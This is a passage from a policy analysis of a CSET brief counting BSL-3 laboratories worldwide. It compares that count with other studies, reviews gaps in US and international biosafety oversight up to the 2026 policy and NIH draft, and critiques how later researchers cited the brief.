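The total from Muluneh and colleagues is eight times the number of institutions in the brief. Much of that difference must come from counting laboratories rather than institutions, since many institutions have several laboratories. The number of countries is a fairer comparison, because any country with a BSL-3 laboratory also has an institution that hosts it. The study counted 149 countries and the brief counted 58, so the brief's search of English-language papers may have missed more than half of the countries that have such laboratories.

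The study supports the brief on one point, that the United States comes first by a wide margin. The study places 47.1 percent of laboratories, or roughly 1,660, in the United States, while the brief places 34 percent of institutions there. The study's share may be higher because American institutions have more laboratories each than institutions elsewhere. But American laboratories may also be easier to find by any method, in which case the study shares some of the brief's bias.

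Even a total of 3,515 laboratories is probably too low, at least if "laboratory" means the same thing as in the British figures. That total leaves about 1,860 for the 148 countries other than the United States, and Britain alone had about 600 in 2007, almost a third of that number.

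## What the report says about oversight and how others have used it

Counts of American BSL-3 laboratories disagree partly because no federal rule requires them all to register. Schuerger and colleagues discuss this gap briefly. Two federal programs oversee BSL-3 research in certain circumstances, but many experiments fall outside both.

### What the American programs leave out

The Select Agent Program covers a list of particular pathogens. GAO summarized the strict duties of registered laboratories in 2026. The government vets everyone who will have access to a listed agent. The laboratory must keep a current inventory, hold yearly drills, immediately report any theft, loss or release, and admit federal inspectors without notice. But the list is limited to agents that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, and it omits some that scientists normally grow at BSL-3, including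 the tuberculosis bacterium.

The NIH Guidelines instead apply to research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or manufactured. Schuerger and colleagues describe them as covering institutions with federal funding. More precisely, according to GAO, an institution must follow them in all such research if NIH funds any of it. The institution registers its biosafety committee with NIH but not its laboratories.

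A university that tests drugs on ordinary tuberculosis bacteria may therefore run a BSL-3 laboratory that appears in neither program's records. The institution may still oversee such work itself, as Vinhas, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, a review that focuses on Brazil. But neither program gives federal officials a way to count the laboratory or learn about its accidents.

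According to the brief, oversight is even looser outside the United States. WHO publishes guidance, but each country and researcher decides how to apply it, and no international body monitors or regulates the work. In September 2026, Garbuglia and colleagues wrote that there was still no comprehensive international registry of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. They cite a finding that 91.6 percent of countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no guidelines on dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results could easily be misused to do serious harm. Of the 34 African countries that report a BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or training requirements.

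Zoppè writes that most countries keep a register of their high-level laboratories, but doesn't name the countries. If that is right, governments already hold much of the missing world list in their files, like the British records that HSE searched when Parliament asked.

### How GAO compared national rules

GAO's 2026 report compared American guidance with the written rules of ten other members of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the European Union and the African Union. Its auditors identified ten "key components" of good practice in the BMBL, such as risk assessment, staff training, emergency response and inventory management. They looked for similar language in each member's public laws, regulations and guidelines.

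Nine of the ten members had documents that matched at least one component. Canada's matched all ten components. China's matched seven and partly matched the other three, while the African Union's fully matched only one. Japan's matched none, because its government had no public biosafety guidance for pathogens in general. Two of its documents covered only genetically modified organisms, although Japanese officials told GAO that research institutes generally consider these documents in other work. The NIH Guidelines in the United States are similarly limited, but the BMBL includes advice on ordinary pathogens.

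GAO did not check whether any member implements or enforces its rules, so a close match is weak evidence that laboratories are safe. It also compared the rules with an advisory handbook that American laboratories need not follow. A country's rating can depend heavily on the standard used. Australia's national documents fully matched four of GAO's ten components, perhaps because its states and territories have their own legislation. But Garbuglia and colleagues report that the King's College London researchers gave Australia 18 points out of 20 for biosafety, among the highest scores in their study.

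### American policy since 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, for example, and could have serious consequences for society. The order called for ending federal funding of such research in countries of concern, such as China, and suspending that funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH announced that it would accept no new grant applications for this work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

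Two provisions of the order relate to the gap described in the brief. One gave the White House science office 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal money. The other required the new policy to create a public source of information about such research, within the limits of national security and intellectual property. Both provisions concern kinds of research, so neither would produce a list of BSL-3 laboratories.

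The new policy was due in September 2025, but the administration did not release it until July 28, 2026 (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and sends possible cases to a single independent review board. Institutions with federal funding must also report any such research they do with other money. Institutions without federal funding do not have to follow the policy, but they may lose eligibility for it if they do such research without equivalent oversight. A working group will consider further measures on private research.

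The policy defines life sciences research to include building and renovating BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, so a federal agency that wants to pay for a laboratory abroad must make sure that the host institution meets American biosafety standards. This could affect future projects like the foreign-aid laboratories that Schuerger and colleagues describe. The policy does not change the Select Agent rules or set up a register of laboratories. Federal agencies had 120 days, until November 2026, to give institutions detailed guidance.

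A separate NIH proposal would do more to close the gap. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that the agency's biosafety modernization initiative produced in August 2026. The draft would replace the NIH Guidelines and extend NIH's rules from modified organisms to all research with biological agents that cause human disease. An institution with any NIH funding would have to follow the policy in all such research, including research NIH doesn't fund. Public comment closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

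The table applies the current and proposed rules to five invented cases, all at BSL-3.

| Work | Select Agent Program | NIH Guidelines | NIH draft policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on unmodified plague bacteria at a company without NIH funding | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| NIH-funded research on genetically modified tuberculosis bacteria at a university | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
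| Research on unmodified tuberculosis bacteria at the same university | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Research on unmodified tuberculosis bacteria at a company without NIH funding | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tuberculosis diagnosis, without research, at a hospital | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The draft would cover much of the university research that neither program covers now. It would still leave out private companies without NIH funding and laboratories that do only diagnostic work, which a search of publications is also likely to miss.

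The draft would also require institutions to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures, and post the reports on a public website, according to a comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). Currently, outsiders can get incident reports through a freedom of information request. The published reports could reveal laboratories that never publish papers, but only after an incident.

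According to NIH's summary of the main changes, institutions would file a written assurance, valid for four years, that they will comply. The summary does not include a register of laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues come closer to proposing an international register, because they call for an independent international body to audit high-containment laboratories, and such a body would need to know where the laboratories are.

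### Would a full list help governments?

Schuerger and colleagues make no detailed recommendations. They do not propose a register, a change to the select agent list or a new regulator. Their policy argument is a single sentence at the end of the brief about the value of a full picture. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments make better decisions about high-containment research if they know who does it and where.
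2. Existing rules do not give them that knowledge.
3. Searches of publications, together with later work on institutions that do not publish in English, can help supply it.

The evidence for the claim about existing rules is strong, at least for the United States. The value of knowing the locations is more debatable, because knowing where a laboratory is doesn't show what happens inside it. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a 2014 case involving two government laboratories, whose locations the government already knew. Staff at a CDC influenza laboratory, working at BSL-3, contaminated a mild bird flu strain with the highly dangerous H5N1 strain and sent the culture to the second laboratory, which discovered the mistake.

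Officials also did not need a map of BSL-3 laboratories to write the 2026 US policy. Within the United States, whether an experiment can receive federal funding depends mainly on what it could do to a pathogen. Abroad, it also depends on the country, because the policy bans federal funding of life sciences research in countries of concern and limits it in countries with inadequate oversight.

A list of locations is still useful. Inspectors need to know that a laboratory exists before they can visit it, and Vinhas and colleagues argue that comparing laboratory sites with population density can help to limit the harm if containment fails. Publications can also show what research a laboratory does, since a methods section normally names the pathogen and describes the experiment. Schuerger and a different group of CSET colleagues used this kind of information in *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function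 Research Landscape* (2023). They combined machine learning with expert review to study about 7,000 papers on gain of function and loss of function, in which research weakens or removes a trait. Combining the data on locations and experiments would show which experiments each institution does, and that would be much more useful to a regulator than a count.

Publication searches are biased toward open institutions, which also matters for policy. Vinhas and colleagues suspect that countries with looser rules have more laboratories than the brief found. An official who used the map to decide where to send inspectors would focus on the institutions that already disclose the most. Scientists might also respond by leaving the containment level out of their papers, which would make the next map less complete. A compulsory register would avoid both problems because it would not depend on what scientists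 publish.

Openness may also create security risks. According to Zoppè, some BSL-4 laboratories operate with some secrecy because they are military, protect industrial property, or do work that might be easy to misuse. Under the U.S. Government policy, institutions are not to release information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of their research. Zoppè nevertheless calls for more transparency, arguing that the risks extend beyond laboratory workers to public health and the environment.

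The two positions are easier to reconcile for a list of institutions than for a list of what those institutions store. GAO's examples of sensitive information include security plans and inventories, and the case for keeping those private is much stronger than the case for hiding the existence of a BSL-3 laboratory at a university whose scientists mention it in their papers. A government could also keep a complete register for its own use and publish only totals. Schuerger and colleagues did something similar when they published counts by country and named very few institutions.

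The 2026 policy provides a concrete test of the concern about excessive rules. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that stopping this work would leave the country less able to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the statement, along with an ASM official's view that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. NTI, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic threats, made a similar objection to the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, while welcoming parts of it. These objections are predictions, and it is too early to know whether the policy will stop valuable work. A list of laboratories would help a government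 decide where to spend money on facilities and training, though it would not settle which experiments are too dangerous.

### How later researchers have used the brief

Two journal articles from autumn 2025 used the brief's figures, and both show how easily readers can misunderstand them.

Vinhas and colleagues rely on the brief for the world distribution of BSL-3 laboratories. They attribute the American lead in BSL-3 "infrastructure" to strict federal oversight of research on high-risk pathogens. In the brief, Schuerger and colleagues explained only why so many American institutions *publish* BSL-3 work, and they credited the rules on federal grants. Vinhas and colleagues also mention the duty to publish, but they use an explanation of why American laboratories are easy to find to explain why there are so many. Strict oversight is an odd explanation, too, because their review describes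 how much BSL-3 work the federal programs leave out.

The brief found five institutions with BSL-3 laboratories in Brazil, but the same review reports that a health ministry plan begun in 2002 produced 12 such laboratories, and more recent data show 13. Vinhas and colleagues suggest that the ministry's laboratories published less because they switched to diagnosing COVID-19. The one in the state of Bahia did only diagnostic work until early 2023. But the brief's search covered papers from 2006 onward, so the pandemic could have reduced publications in at most the last two of the 16 years. The counts may also differ partly because one institution can run several laboratories. Some of the ministry's laboratories may have published little even before the pandemic, because the ministry built the network for diagnosis.

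The other article, *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Ross Tieman and two colleagues modeled how a pandemic might spread through international travel in its first 30 days, after a natural outbreak or a laboratory leak. They estimated each country's potential for a leak by multiplying the total floor area of its BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories by a score for how weak its biosafety rules were. India accounted for about 30 percent of the modeled risk from leaks, the United States for 11 percent and China for 6 percent.

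Tieman and colleagues took their laboratory data from the King's College London project and used the CSET brief only as a cross-check. The brief reports 57 BSL-3 locations, and the King's project lists 55 active BSL-3+ laboratories. Tieman and colleagues call the closeness of these numbers "somewhat suspicious", since BSL-3+ laboratories should be a small subset of all BSL-3 laboratories. They suggest that the brief may have missed laboratories that don't publish and that countries may use the labels inconsistently.

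A "location" in the brief is a country or territory, so the comparison was between a count of countries and a count of laboratories. The brief's count of 435 institutions, about eight times the 55 BSL-3+ laboratories, would have been a better match. Schuerger and colleagues are partly to blame, because two of their chart titles say "labs" or "laboratories" where the data are counts of institutions.

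The mistake did not affect the model's results, because the model uses none of the brief's numbers. The model also left out ordinary BSL-3 laboratories, where five of the six SARS escapes in 2003 occurred. The brief could not have supplied the data needed to include them, because it gives neither the size of the laboratories nor any measure of how well their countries regulate them.

The brief has had little visible effect on federal policy. Neither the 2025 executive order nor the 2026 policy cites it, though such documents seldom cite research. Schuerger and colleagues said in 2022 that they were studying institutions that publish in Chinese, but it is unclear whether they finished that study. Both 2025 articles still used the English-language results.
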